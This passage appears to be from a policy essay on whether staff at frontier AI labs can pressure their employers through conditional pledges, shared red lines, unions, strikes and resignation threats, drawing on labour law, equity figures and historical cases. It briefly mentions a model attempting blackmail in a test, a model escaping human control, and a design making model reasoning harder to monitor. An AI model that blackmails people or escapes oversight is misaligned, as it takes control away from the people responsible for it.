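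Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected to the fallback itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik (2026) argued that it is almost the same as openly nationalist plans to dominate AI, because in both, people who consider themselves the good side speed up the development of a dangerous technology to reach it before the bad side does. He claimed only medium confidence in this, but if he is right, staff who stay to keep a careful lab ahead are contributing to the race they fear.

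Worried staff could also stay and refuse the tasks they think harmful, forcing the company either to tolerate them or to fire them and justify it to the rest of its staff. But the company could avoid this by giving them harmless work with no influence and waiting for a better excuse to fire them. Refusals are also harder for outsiders to verify than resignations.

Pamela Mishkin urged employees who stay to ask how to use their leverage. Her advice is hard to combine with Alexander's argument against quitting, because an employee who has decided that the lab needs her inside cannot easily convince her managers that she will leave. Alexander later wrote that the argument over quitting had not settled the matter, and then turned to strikes and staff organisations in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*. A strike suits his position better than a resignation threat, since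 strikers can withhold their work and still intend to come back.

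## The view that the threat works only if organised in advance

A lab that cannot easily replace its researchers has reason to fear losing a group of them, but someone has to organise the group. Suppose 200 people at a lab would each resign over a reckless release if the other 199 did too. None of them wants to resign alone, because she would lose her job and probably change nothing. If each waits for the others, all 200 stay, and management never finds out that they were willing to go. On this view, resignation threats usually fail because staff start looking for one another only after the dispute has begun.

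In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how much a crowd's behaviour can depend on one person. He imagined 100 people in a square who might riot. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. If the thresholds run from 0 to 99, the person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 follows, and eventually all 100 riot. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2, the first person still starts, but nobody joins. An observer would conclude that the first crowd was full of violent people and the second had only one, although the two crowds are almost identical.

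Less contrived crowds can be just as unpredictable. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, about four people riot when the standard deviation is 12, and practically everyone does when it is 13.

A lab researcher's threshold is the number of colleagues who must resign before she will. An executive who counts the resignations so far learns very little about how many more people are close to leaving, and the staff know little more. The model is crude because it gives everyone the same influence, when one respected team leader might persuade thirty people who would ignore a stranger. But it explains why organisers care so much about the first few people. Organisers can lower thresholds by reducing the financial risk of acting, as some Google employees tried to do in 2018 with a strike fund for colleagues opposed to the censored search engine. They can also arrange things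 so that nobody has to go first.

### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

The conditional pledge that a LessWrong contributor proposed in May 2026 takes the second approach. Organisers would first survey researchers at the leading labs about the circumstances in which they would stop advancing AI models. The answers would help the organisers choose N, the number of people at each lab who must sign, and K, the number of months the signatories would stop for.

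Granovetter's example shows why this could help. In the crowd where one man riots alone, the thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3 and so on up to 99. If those 100 people could sign a pledge that took effect at 100 signatures, all of them could sign safely, because each would be acting with 99 others and nobody's threshold is higher than 99.

The pledge only works if people keep it. Suppose ten of the 100, chosen at random, do not. The other 90 stop work, but those who wanted at least 90 companions go back, which leaves about 80. Some of these now have too few companions, and the stoppage shrinks until almost nobody is left. Organisers could guard against this by signing up many people who would have acted in a much smaller group. They could also set N higher, but then the pledge would be less likely to take effect.

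A website would publish the number of signatures at each lab, with letters in place of the labs' names, so that signatories could see when the trigger was close and make plans. The proposal follows the example of biologists who had worked towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image molecules, and agreed to stop because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Its author thinks that even a failed pledge would be useful, because researchers' reluctance to act would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself. That is optimistic, since executives could just as easily cite a low total as evidence that their staff are content.

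The author also listed obstacles, without claiming to have solved them:

- Organisers must check that each signatory really works at a lab, and the author saw no risk-free way to verify a work email address.
- The survey would probably need approval from a research ethics board, so the organisers would need a university or similar institution as a partner.
- Signatories who walked out against their managers' wishes could lose their jobs and reputations, and foreign staff could lose their visas.
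- Some people could not go without pay for K months.
- Researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek, which are on the draft list of labs, might attract the attention of the Chinese government.

Leaving out the Chinese labs would make the trigger easier to reach, but Western researchers might then refuse to sign. One reader of the proposal estimated that the less trustworthy developers were only two to five months behind the leader. If so, a year's stoppage would achieve little unless staff at those developers joined it.

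The pledge also lacks a demand, which limits its use in bargaining with an employer. Once enough people have signed, they stop work whatever management does, so management gains nothing by making a concession. To turn the pledge into a threat, organisers would have to add a condition that the lab could meet.

### A shared agreement on red lines

The signatories of a shared resignation agreement would promise to leave if the lab crossed any of the red lines listed in it.

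A researcher can already write down her own red lines and show them to her manager. But if the company later abandons a safety commitment, she has only her own list, and each of her worried colleagues has a slightly different one. If hundreds of them had signed the same text, management could clearly predict how they would respond.

An outside trustee could hold the names and tell the company only how many people had signed. Management could not then pick out signatories to fire or win over one at a time. But it also could not tell whether forty signatures came from the people running the next training run or from people it could replace within a few months, and the scarcity argument depends on the signatories being hard to replace. The trustee could publish totals for each team, but in a team of six that would nearly identify the signatories.

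Encryption might reduce the need to trust anyone with the names. Callisto, a non-profit that helps survivors of sexual assault, developed a system in which people can confidentially record an attacker's name, and a lawyer contacts them only if enough people name the same person. A similar system could keep signatures sealed until enough people had signed.

Choosing the red lines is the hardest part. Each must be serious enough that people would give up their jobs and shares over it, and early enough that their leaving would make a difference. Few people would give up millions of dollars because a model attempted blackmail in a test. Many more might leave if a model had escaped human control for good, but by then resigning would be of little use. Staff also disagree about which dangers are real, so every extra line may put off people who would have accepted the rest.

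Suppose the signatories agree to resign if the lab releases a model that its own tests rate as critically dangerous in cyberattacks, unless outsiders have reviewed it. The lab could change the definition of "critical", run fewer tests or choose a friendly reviewer without triggering the resignations. It could also keep the model for internal use, where it might speed up research just as much. A broader phrase such as "reckless release" would close these loopholes, but staff would argue about what counted as reckless just when they needed to act together. The trustee could decide whether a release was reckless, but only with access to confidential test results, and could not make anyone resign.

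Red lines that require the company to do something by a certain date are easier to check, because everyone can see whether, for example, a lab has hired an independent evaluator by 1 March. But a company can hire an evaluator on time and ignore its findings, so signatories would still need a way to respond to moves that the text does not cover.

### Staff councils and unions

A standing organisation could respond to such moves as they happened. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander proposes that safety-conscious staff set one up informally by putting up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" and finding at least two employees to stand behind it. He says they could call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile.

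Alexander does not expect such groups to seek official status. An official American union needs the support of a majority of the workers it would represent. It can then require the company to bargain in good faith, though not to agree to anything. He thinks it would also have less freedom than an unofficial group to campaign on matters unrelated to the workplace.

Such a group could press the company to keep the promises it made in September 2026, when executives were endorsing slower development, and to disclose how it divides its computing power. Alexander thinks the group could also help well-meaning executives, because outsiders would find their promises easier to believe if someone inside the company could investigate and protest when they broke one.

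A common objection is that unions serve their members, whose interests may differ from everyone else's. Coal miners' unions have rarely campaigned to leave coal in the ground, and staff who own shares in a lab may want it to sell as much as possible. An informal group of worried staff avoids this problem because it does not need a majority, but without one, management can dismiss it as a minority.

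### What American law protects

Alexander relies on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which governs relations between most private employers and their staff. Section 7 of the Act protects concerted activity, in which employees act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. Alexander is right that two people can be enough for this protection to apply. In 1962 the Supreme Court held that the Washington Aluminum Company could not fire seven non-union workers for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop after the furnace broke down.

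But Alexander goes too far when he says that concerted activity covers "anything vaguely labor-activism-shaped". In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court protected a newsletter that dealt partly with the minimum wage and state labour law, but warned that some causes are too remote from employees' interests to qualify. A protest about the risk of human extinction might well be too remote. Alexander acknowledges this problem and suggests starting with issues that also affect working conditions, such as whistleblower protection or the size of the safety team. The issue he favours most is the automation of AI research, because it would threaten the researchers' own jobs and might attract colleagues who do not worry about extinction.

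The Act protects employees who strike over their working conditions, but generally not those who stay on the payroll and refuse part of their work. A researcher who came to the office and did only safety projects, as the conditional pledge would allow, could therefore be fired even if her grievance was about working conditions. A group that jointly refused to build a certain kind of model, a tactic Alexander suggests, could be fired too.

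Even an official union would have no right to bargain over most of what safety staff care about. The employer must bargain over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". Under *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), either side may raise other subjects, but neither may insist on them as a condition of signing a contract. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), the Supreme Court held that a company need not bargain over its decision to close part of its business, only over the effects on its workers. By that reasoning, a lab could probably refuse to discuss whether to train a model that automates research, but would have to discuss what happened to the researchers the model replaced.

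The Act does not protect supervisors, whom it defines as people with authority to hire, fire, discipline or responsibly direct others using their own judgement. Supervisors can still join a union, but the company does not have to treat them as part of the union and can usually fire them for joining. Someone who leads a research project is a supervisor only if she actually has this kind of authority over colleagues.

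The courts also deny labour-law protection to managers who help make the employer's policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court classed the university's professors as managers because they largely decided what it taught and whom it admitted. Safety researchers who won a real say over what their lab released might also be classed as managers and lose their protection.

Employers can also replace people who strike for better terms. In *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938), the Supreme Court ruled against a telegraph company for refusing to take back the strikers most active in the union, but said it did not have to dismiss replacement workers to make room for returning strikers. Replaced strikers have a right to suitable jobs as they open up, unless they have found equivalent work elsewhere. Staff who strike over an unfair labour practice, such as firing organisers, can return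 even if the company has to let their replacements go, but people who resign have neither right.

These rules have led some people who want staff to organise to doubt that a union would help. Matt Bruenig, a labour lawyer who used to work for the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces the Act, largely disagreed with one of them in a thread on X and persuaded him that a union was possible. The rules do leave room for one, since most researchers are probably not supervisors. A union contract could also cover matters that directly affect resignation threats, such as severance pay and what happens to unvested equity during a strike. If staff could afford to leave, management would have more reason to believe that they might.

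### Agreements between staff at rival labs

Alexander thinks staff at different labs could agree to slow down, which their executives avoid doing for fear of antitrust law. He imagines OpenAI's leaders asking researchers to switch to a "looped transformer", a design that would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The researchers object, and Altman answers that Anthropic will build one first if OpenAI doesn't. The researchers call colleagues at Anthropic, who promise to strike if their company builds one. If both groups keep their word, neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead.

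Labour groups have more freedom than companies to make such agreements. Congress exempted much union activity from antitrust law in 1914 and 1932, and in *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941) the Supreme Court held that the exemption applies as long as a union pursues its own interests and does not combine with non-labour groups. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company accused the miners' union of agreeing with large operators to impose wages that smaller mines could not afford. The Court held that a union would lose its exemption by making such an agreement.

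An agreement between staff would therefore be safest legally if executives were not involved. Yet Alexander's plan appeals most to executives who want to slow down and need someone else to arrange it. If they encouraged it, they would weaken the legal protection that made it useful. Alexander concedes that his example may be on the border of legality, and says this might depend on whether the deal looked like a private understanding between Altman and Amodei. Executives also could not set up a friendly staff council to make the deal, because American law forbids employers to dominate or finance a labour organisation.

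Courts might also decide that a dispute over a model's design is not a labour dispute. The closest precedent comes from American dockworkers, who refused to handle Soviet cargo in 1980 after the invasion of Afghanistan. In *Jacksonville Bulk Terminals v. International Longshoremen's Association* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a political motive did not remove the dockworkers' protection against court orders to go back to work. In another case that year, it held that the same boycott was illegal because it put pressure on neutral businesses. Staff who stopped work over their own lab's product would have a better case on that point, but they could still be fired if their demand had too little to do with working conditions.

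Alexander would welcome a doubtful case anyway. He expects AI to match people at most work before the courts reach a decision, and he thinks the publicity would help and the penalties would probably be mild. The publicity may help, but the staff would bear the penalties.

He points out that even a successful agreement between two labs would leave out Meta and DeepSeek. It might be most useful as a model that governments could later enforce on every lab.

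### What staff have organised so far

The largest joint action across the labs is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement asking the American government to help prepare for a slowdown. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, reported more than 1,100 signatures at its launch, from nearly a dozen companies. The signatories "request that the U.S. government support an international effort" to develop ways of pacing AI development, but the statement does not commit them to anything, such as stopping work or resigning if the government refuses.

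The signatures are a poor guide to how many people would join a stoppage. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. But the statement did show staff which of their colleagues were worried enough to say so publicly, which is some of the information that Granovetter's crowd lacked.

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* compares the number of signatures from each company with the number of people who listed it as their employer on LinkedIn. About 9.8% had signed at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind, which suggests that all were far from a majority. These figures probably understate support among researchers, since the totals include many people in other jobs, and prominent staff signed at a much higher rate.

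The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff aims for more lasting pressure. It began as an informal side project to win "stronger safeguards", according to The Irish Times. By November, Alexander wrote, it was helping employees who wanted to organise and looking into other ways to do more. Supporters of advance organisation recommend this groundwork, but helping people to organise falls short of having members who have promised to act.

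Staff at Google DeepMind in London have gone furthest towards a formal union. In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union there voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. That union and Unite asked management to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 staff. DeepMind pointed out to Fortune (2026) that its staff as a whole had not voted.

Their grievance was mainly about military work. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* lists their demands, including an end to the use of Google's AI by Israel and the American military, an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. DeepMind staff in several countries were also considering "research strikes", in which they would avoid work likely to significantly improve core products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant.

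In The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), a DeepMind software developer said employees were organising because management had ignored two petitions, each signed by hundreds of them. If management also ignored the union, the developer said, members would discuss a research strike or stopping work on improvements to Gemini.

Two weeks later, management declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), a sympathetic account of the campaign, reported that staff had still not held their formal vote by 1 December. By then the union hoped to represent about 1,200 people. Organisers wanted more than half of them to vote and a majority of voters to say yes,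 and as few as 301 yes votes could meet both goals. A win on that scale would get them recognition without showing that enough people would join a strike.

Management argues that a recognised union could negotiate only over matters such as pay, hours and holidays. Management is broadly right about what the union could force it to discuss. When a British employer refuses to recognise a union voluntarily, the legal procedure gives the union the right to bargain over those three subjects unless both sides agree to add others. British law also protects strikers only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as terms of employment or the allocation of work. A demand for the right to refuse certain projects would probably meet that test better than a demand that Google cancel a military contract.

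The clearest concession at DeepMind so far followed a public resignation. Sofia Liguori, a researcher involved in the union campaign, left over military contracts that she thought did not require enough human oversight. She also published her employment contract, which barred her for life from criticising the company. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind is looking to amend such clauses in existing contracts, and that staff think the bad publicity may have made management more cautious in dealing with the union. Liguori said that DeepMind could not afford a strike, but that staff were not close to one.

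Staff at other labs have also won concessions without much formal organisation, which counts against the view that they must organise first. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group after some researchers openly criticised it. Employees also said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it, including an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI attributed its policy positions to what it was seeing in its own technology, and people close to the labs told Curi that executives were also adapting to a political backlash. Even if the staff deserve most of the credit, cancelling a donation or backing a bill is a much smaller concession than cancelling a model.

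Informal influence did not protect the three employees whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. A recognised union could have done more for them. Most American employers can dismiss people without giving a reason, but union contracts usually let a dismissed member take the case to an arbitrator, who can order the company to reinstate them unless it had just cause for the dismissal. The informal group that Alexander recommends would have no contract, so it could only protest.

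## When a resignation threat is believed

An organised group of staff still has to convince executives that its members would really leave, and that losing them would cost the lab more than giving way. Let k be the number of people who would go, L(k) the lab's loss if they did, D the cost of the concession, and p management's estimate of the chance that those k people would go. Management then does better to yield if

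p × L(k) > D

Once management has refused, a researcher can no longer win the concession by leaving. She leaves only if what she would still gain, such as a clear conscience, a reputation for integrity or the freedom to warn outsiders, is worth more to her than what she would lose.

As a hypothetical example, a researcher might value a safer release at $10 million of her own money, the cost of leaving at $3 million, and the benefits of leaving even if the lab refuses, such as a clear conscience, at $2 million. She would gladly give up $3 million to get the safer release, so she can sincerely threaten to resign. But once the lab has refused, resigning would cost her $3 million and bring only $2 million in benefits, so she would stay. If executives can guess these figures, they will put p, the probability that she resigns after a refusal, close to zero.

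The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who make a threat would usually rather not carry it out when the time comes, so they have to commit themselves beforehand in a way the other side can see. In 1965, the game theorist Reinhard Selten turned this idea into a formal test. A plan passes only if every step would still be worth taking when it came due, including steps nobody expects to reach.

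### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Staff demand that a lab delay a model, and the delay would cost the lab $1 billion. Each of the first 20 people to leave would cost the lab $30 million, because their colleagues could cover some of the work. Each departure after that would cost $100 million, because whole projects would begin to stop.

| People who would leave | Loss to the lab | Management yields if p is above |
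|---|---|---|
| 10 | $300 million | never |
| 20 | $600 million | never |
| 25 | $1.1 billion | 91% |
| 40 | $2.6 billion | 38% |
| 60 | $4.6 billion | 22% |

A threat by forty people can succeed even if management thinks they probably won't resign, whereas management refuses ten people even if it is certain they will.

The forty also need to act together. If management thinks there is a 50% chance that all forty will leave and a 50% chance that none will, its expected loss is $1.3 billion and it gives in. If it thinks each will decide independently, with a 50% chance of leaving, it still expects 20 departures on average. But it is unlikely to lose many more than 20, so its expected loss is only about $690 million and it refuses.

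Management can also pay people to stay. If $20 million each would keep all forty, the lab would spend $800 million, which is $200 million less than a delay would cost, and release the model on time. The staff would have to turn the money down for their threat to work.

Real executives don't know any of these quantities precisely. They may also expect that giving in would encourage further demands, which would make D larger than the loss from one delay.

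### Shares that staff would forfeit

Unvested equity is probably the largest cost of leaving for most people at the leading labs. Technology companies commonly grant shares that vest over four years, with none vesting in the first 12 months. OpenAI halved that initial wait to six months in April 2025 and abolished it in December (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, citing the Wall Street Journal). xAI had made a similar change that summer. OpenAI was competing hard for recruits, and it wanted new employees to take risks without worrying about being dismissed before they received any shares.

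Abolishing the wait before the first shares vest also made it cheaper for new employees to quit on principle. At Anthropic, where the wait was still six months in 2026, Coxon left after four months and gave up all his shares. But the change affects only the first few months of a grant, and most of the money comes later.

The amount of money at stake became clearer on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public, at $83 each. Cameron (2026) reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* that the company's staff held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at fixed prices averaging $2.91. They also held more than 1.1 billion shares in other forms.

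According to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, the gains on the options came to $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested. The unvested $46 billion is about $8.7 million for each of the company's roughly 5,300 employees, not counting any other unvested shares. Individual amounts vary widely, because people who joined early received far more shares for each dollar of their grant.

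Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, calculates that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million at today's value once they all vest. If they vest evenly over four years, someone who resigned after two would keep about $33 million and forfeit the other $33 million, a sum few people have ever given up in protest.

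Still, the $33 million she keeps makes the threat easier to believe. She could live on it for the rest of her life, and a second $33 million would probably matter less to her than the first. Weinberg adds that many early employees have grown increasingly alarmed about advanced AI. Nicholas Joseph, who is responsible for training Anthropic's models, signed the July petition. Some of the people the company most needs are therefore both worried and rich enough to leave.

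Most of their colleagues are in a weaker position. Anthropic had only 940 employees at the end of 2024, so more than four in five of its staff have been there for less than two years and probably have most of their shares still to come. Hill, a market where staff trade private shares, estimates that about 5,100 employees hold equity worth more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimates that roughly 2,800 current and former staff have at least $1 million in vested equity. Both figures come from models, but they are consistent with a large group of employees whose vested equity will reach $1 million only if they stay.

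Anthropic staff have behaved as if they understood what their shares could be worth. In February 2026 investors were ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from employees with at least a year's service, at a price that valued the company at about $350 billion (Outlook Business, *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*). Staff sold fewer than the investors wanted (SightsIn Plus, *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares*, 2026), and by November the company was worth about five times as much. Andrew Benson, Hill's chief executive, said that very few people had left and that staff knew what they would be giving up, but he could not tell whether people stayed for the shares or because they liked their jobs (International Business Times UK, *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*).

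Anthropic also matches employees' gifts of vested shares to charity. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, those who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of these shares and Anthropic will give three times as many, while later recruits can pledge up to a quarter and get an equal match. If an early employee with $10 million still to vest planned to pledge half of it, resigning would cost her $5 million and her chosen charities $20 million. An employee who wants to fund AI safety research could reasonably conclude that she will do more good by staying until her shares vest. This argument appeals most to unselfish people, whose threats to leave would otherwise be the easiest to believe.

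### Selling shares and going public

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly. Employees other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its first results. After that, most must commit in writing to the number, price and date of each sale, and many must then wait 60 days, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. The early sales are also open to former employees, as Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains, so someone who resigns can still sell shares she already owns.

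A stock-market listing also changes what management could lose. At the end of the first day of trading, the company was worth about $1.75 trillion, counting employees' options and restricted shares. If news of a mass resignation cut the price by 1%, shareholders would lose about $17.5 billion. The price might fall further if the company also delayed its main product. Staff planning to resign together would know something that other investors did not, so they could face an insider-trading case if they sold shares because of it, and they would share the loss if they kept them.

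OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026 (Wheatley, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*, 2026), then delayed it. In November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready to list in 2027 (Reuters, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027*, 2026). Until it lists, employees can sell their shares only when the company arranges a private sale. People whose wealth is mostly in shares they can't easily sell will find it harder to go without a salary, so a threat to leave OpenAI might be more believable after the listing.

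### Visas

Some researchers risk their right to stay in the country by resigning. Holders of the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, normally have up to 60 days after a job ends to find another employer to sponsor them, change to a different status or leave. Those who have applied for permanent residence may have to restart part of the process.

A competing lab can solve a foreign researcher's visa problem quickly, because someone who already has an H-1B can usually move to another company without entering the annual lottery again. Universities and non-profit research organisations can hire from outside the lottery, but they must have real work for each person, and few could find it for fifty people in two months. A foreign researcher can therefore threaten to join a competitor more convincingly than to leave the industry, which weakens the position of people who distrust every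 lab.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, staff who left OpenAI also risked losing their vested equity if they refused, as Kokotajlo did, to sign a promise never to criticise the company.

These agreements weakened resignation threats. They raised the cost of leaving for anyone who refused to sign. Those who did sign could not warn anyone, which removed one of the main reasons to leave. Management could therefore expect fewer people to resign on principle and less damage from each resignation.

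After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted in June 2024. The company also told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. Since then, staff who leave have been able to keep what they have earned and speak about their reasons, within the limits of ordinary confidentiality. Many staff learned from the episode that their paperwork contained terms they had not noticed, so anyone planning a joint resignation has reason to ask a lawyer to read the documents first.

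### What makes a threat easier to believe

A job offer from a competitor reduces most of the losses from resigning. The new employer pays a salary, can sponsor a visa and may replace some of the forfeited shares. In November 2023, Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff did this for hundreds of people.

Swedish nurses used the same method on a much smaller scale. In autumn 1998, 150 nurses at a heart and chest intensive care unit in Umeå publicly advertised for new employers, though they apparently wanted to keep their flexible working hours more than they wanted to leave. According to Eurofound's *Nurses resign seek better pay and conditions*, the employer gave in only after 26 of them had left, so it presumably doubted the threat until then.

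Offers from competitors may help staff less at the most successful labs. Forty Anthropic researchers who each stood to forfeit $33 million would together lose about $1.3 billion, and few competitors would replace all of it. Outside donors could not replace it either, but a fund could cover a year's living costs. At $400,000 a person, forty people would need $16 million, which their richer colleagues could provide. The fund would most help recent recruits, who have little vested equity and may have families and visas to think about.

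Public signatures make a resignation threat more believable because they make it embarrassing to stay. A researcher who has promised her profession that she will leave, and then stays, looks like someone who doesn't mean what she says, so she has one more reason to go. Anonymous signatures protect people from dismissal but put very little pressure on them to keep their word.

A fixed date makes it harder for a researcher to put off resigning. The strongest version is to hand in notice that takes effect on that date, because she then leaves unless she acts to prevent it, and the company may not let her change her mind. This follows Schelling's advice to deliberately make it harder to back down. But it also gives the company time to prepare, and the company can end her access to its systems the same afternoon she gives notice.

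A reputation for keeping one's word is the hardest of these to build, because most people resign in protest once at most. An organisation that lasts could build one on its members' behalf, but *The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a difficulty with this too. A chain with shops in 20 towns threatens to ruin any competitor that opens nearby. In the last town there is no later competitor to deter, so the chain has no reason to carry out the threat, and the competitor there knows it. Fighting in the 19th town therefore can't deter the competitor in the 20th, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town.

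Selten himself doubted that real shopkeepers would think this way, and later economists showed that a little doubt about the shop's character is enough to make its reputation valuable. The problem would still be worse for AI researchers if Alexander is right that AI may soon do their work, because both they and their managers could foresee the last dispute in which a threat to resign would matter.

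### The Justice Department in March 2004

In March 2004 a small group of American officials prepared to resign over a surveillance programme, and the president changed it. The National Security Agency had been collecting communications without warrants under an order that George W. Bush had to renew every 45 days. Each renewal required the attorney general to certify that the programme was lawful (Brookings' *James Comey's Damning Testimony*). Early that year the Justice Department's legal advisers concluded they could find no adequate basis for it. The attorney general, John Ashcroft, and his deputy, James Comey, decided to oppose the next renewal, due by 11 March (Los Angeles Times' *Panel told of a sickbed face-off*).

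Ashcroft then fell seriously ill. On 10 March two of Bush's senior aides went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, and he refused, saying that Comey was acting in his place. Bush renewed the programme alone the next morning, asserting that his powers as commander in chief overrode other laws, according to Weiner in *James Comey is the right choice to lead the FBI*.

Comey wrote a letter of resignation and planned to hand it in on 12 March. He later told the Senate that several other senior people at the department, as well as FBI director Robert Mueller, were also ready to resign (WUSF, 2007). The journalist Barton Gellman counted at least a dozen others in his book *Angler*, in a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF. Mueller drafted his own letter by hand, saying that he would have to withdraw the FBI from the programme. Ashcroft's chief of staff begged Comey to wait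 a few days so that Ashcroft would be well enough to resign with him.

Bush then told the Justice Department to change the programme, according to The Washington Times (2007). Nobody had to resign.

A dozen or so people could win because losing any of them would have badly hurt the administration. If the attorney general, his deputy and the head of the FBI had all resigned in an election year, Congress and the press would have asked why. The concession was also limited, since most of the wider programme could continue. Truthdig's *Bush Caved on NSA Surveillance After Top Officials Threatened to Resign* reported that the dispute concerned the collection of records about emails and Skype calls.

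The officials also had strong reasons to leave even after Bush had refused them. They were lawyers who thought the programme illegal, and staying to run it could have ruined their reputations, or worse. They had no shares to forfeit, and people with their experience rarely struggle to find work. They were getting ready to leave, and do not seem to have planned a campaign or published any names. Bush changed course after refusing them once, which suggests that he took the danger seriously only when he saw how many would go.

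Most of this story comes from Comey, who told it three years later in a version that is flattering to him, though Mueller's letter supports him on the main point. It is also a poor model for safety staff, because the programme's own rules required the attorney general's certification, and a lab's safety researchers have no such signature to withhold. The concession did not fully last either. By July the administration was again collecting internet records in bulk, this time with the approval of the court that oversees foreign surveillance. The officials may not have minded, because they had objected to the legal basis more than to the collection.

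### Finnish nurses in 2007

The Finnish case involved a thousand times as many people and was about pay. In the autumn of 2007 Tehy, a union of 124,000 health workers, asked for a 24% pay rise over 28 months. The employers offered 12% (BBC News' *Finnish nurses may quit en masse*). Reuters' *Finnish nurses threaten mass resignations over pay* (2007) reported that Tehy had announced that 12,800 members would quit on 19 November, and that another 2,000 were prepared to follow if the union asked them to. Hospital Healthcare Europe's *Wage deal to stop mass nurse resignation in Finland* (2007) put the total as high as 16,000.

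The nurses had done almost everything that makes a threat believable. They had signed a letter a month ahead, and Tehy had given the employers formal notice with a date. They had little to lose, since a nurse's starting salary in the public sector was €1,750 a month and thousands had already moved to Norway and Sweden for better pay. They also had public support, with 61% of about 1,000 people in one telephone poll approving of the planned resignations. The figures are from Jokivuori (2007), *Nurses’ union rejects pay offer and calls for industrial action*.

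The government responded with a law, in force from 17 November, that allowed regional authorities to order health workers to keep working where a shortage seriously endangered patients, even if they had resigned. Each order could last up to a week, and the authorities could renew it and back it with a fine (Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, *The President of the Republic Ratified the Patient Safety Act*, 2007). The prime minister, Matti Vanhanen, criticised Tehy for not warning its members that each of them would have been criminally responsible if a patient had died because of the resignations (Eurofound, *Controversy over law restricting right to strike in healthcare sector*, 2008).

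The employers settled anyway, in a deal reached by a mediation board late on 18 November, hours before the resignations were due to take effect, and the union cancelled them. Tehy's members received rises of 22% to 28% over four years, plus €270 in December. According to EPSU's *Nurses' mass resignations avoided as union signs deal*, the agreement covered only Tehy's members and was separate from the one that other municipal workers had signed.

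The nurses got nearly the total rise they had asked for, but over 48 months instead of 28. Spread evenly, their demand came to about 9.7% a year and the deal to between 5.1% and 6.4%. If the employers' earlier offer of 12% also covered 28 months, it was worth about 5% a year. How much the nurses gained depends on how early the rises arrived and on what they would have got in the last 20 months without a deal. They clearly won something, but the threat probably gained them less than the headline figures suggest.

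Nobody knows how many of the 12,800 would have resigned, because the deal came first. The employers did not need to know, since even a few thousand resignations could have led to deaths. They could also settle by offering part of the money demanded. A demand that a lab cancel a model is harder to compromise on, although the lab could offer a delay or an outside review.

Vanhanen said that Finland must not allow such a situation to happen again. In September 2022, when nurses were again planning mass resignations, parliament passed a similar temporary law with broad support (STTK's *The new controversial Patient Security Act limits the right to strike* (2022)). A lab can't order former employees back to work, but a lab that has given in once has good reason to prepare for the next threat, for example by making sure that more than forty people know how to train its models.

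## Google and DeepMind before 2023: petitions, refusals, resignations and a walkout

The officials in 2004 and the nurses in 2007 could have stopped work that had to continue. Staff at Google seldom had that kind of leverage, but in 2018 they got the company to give up a military contract and a rule that kept employees' complaints out of court, and they may have helped to end a project for a censored search engine. Very few of them threatened to leave, so their successes show how much staff can win without that threat.

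In 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance, several Google engineers explicitly threatened to resign over allegations that the company had assisted the government. According to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018), they confronted Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, and told him that "this isn't why we signed up for the company". A former senior executive who attended the meeting said Hölzle voiced his support for them.

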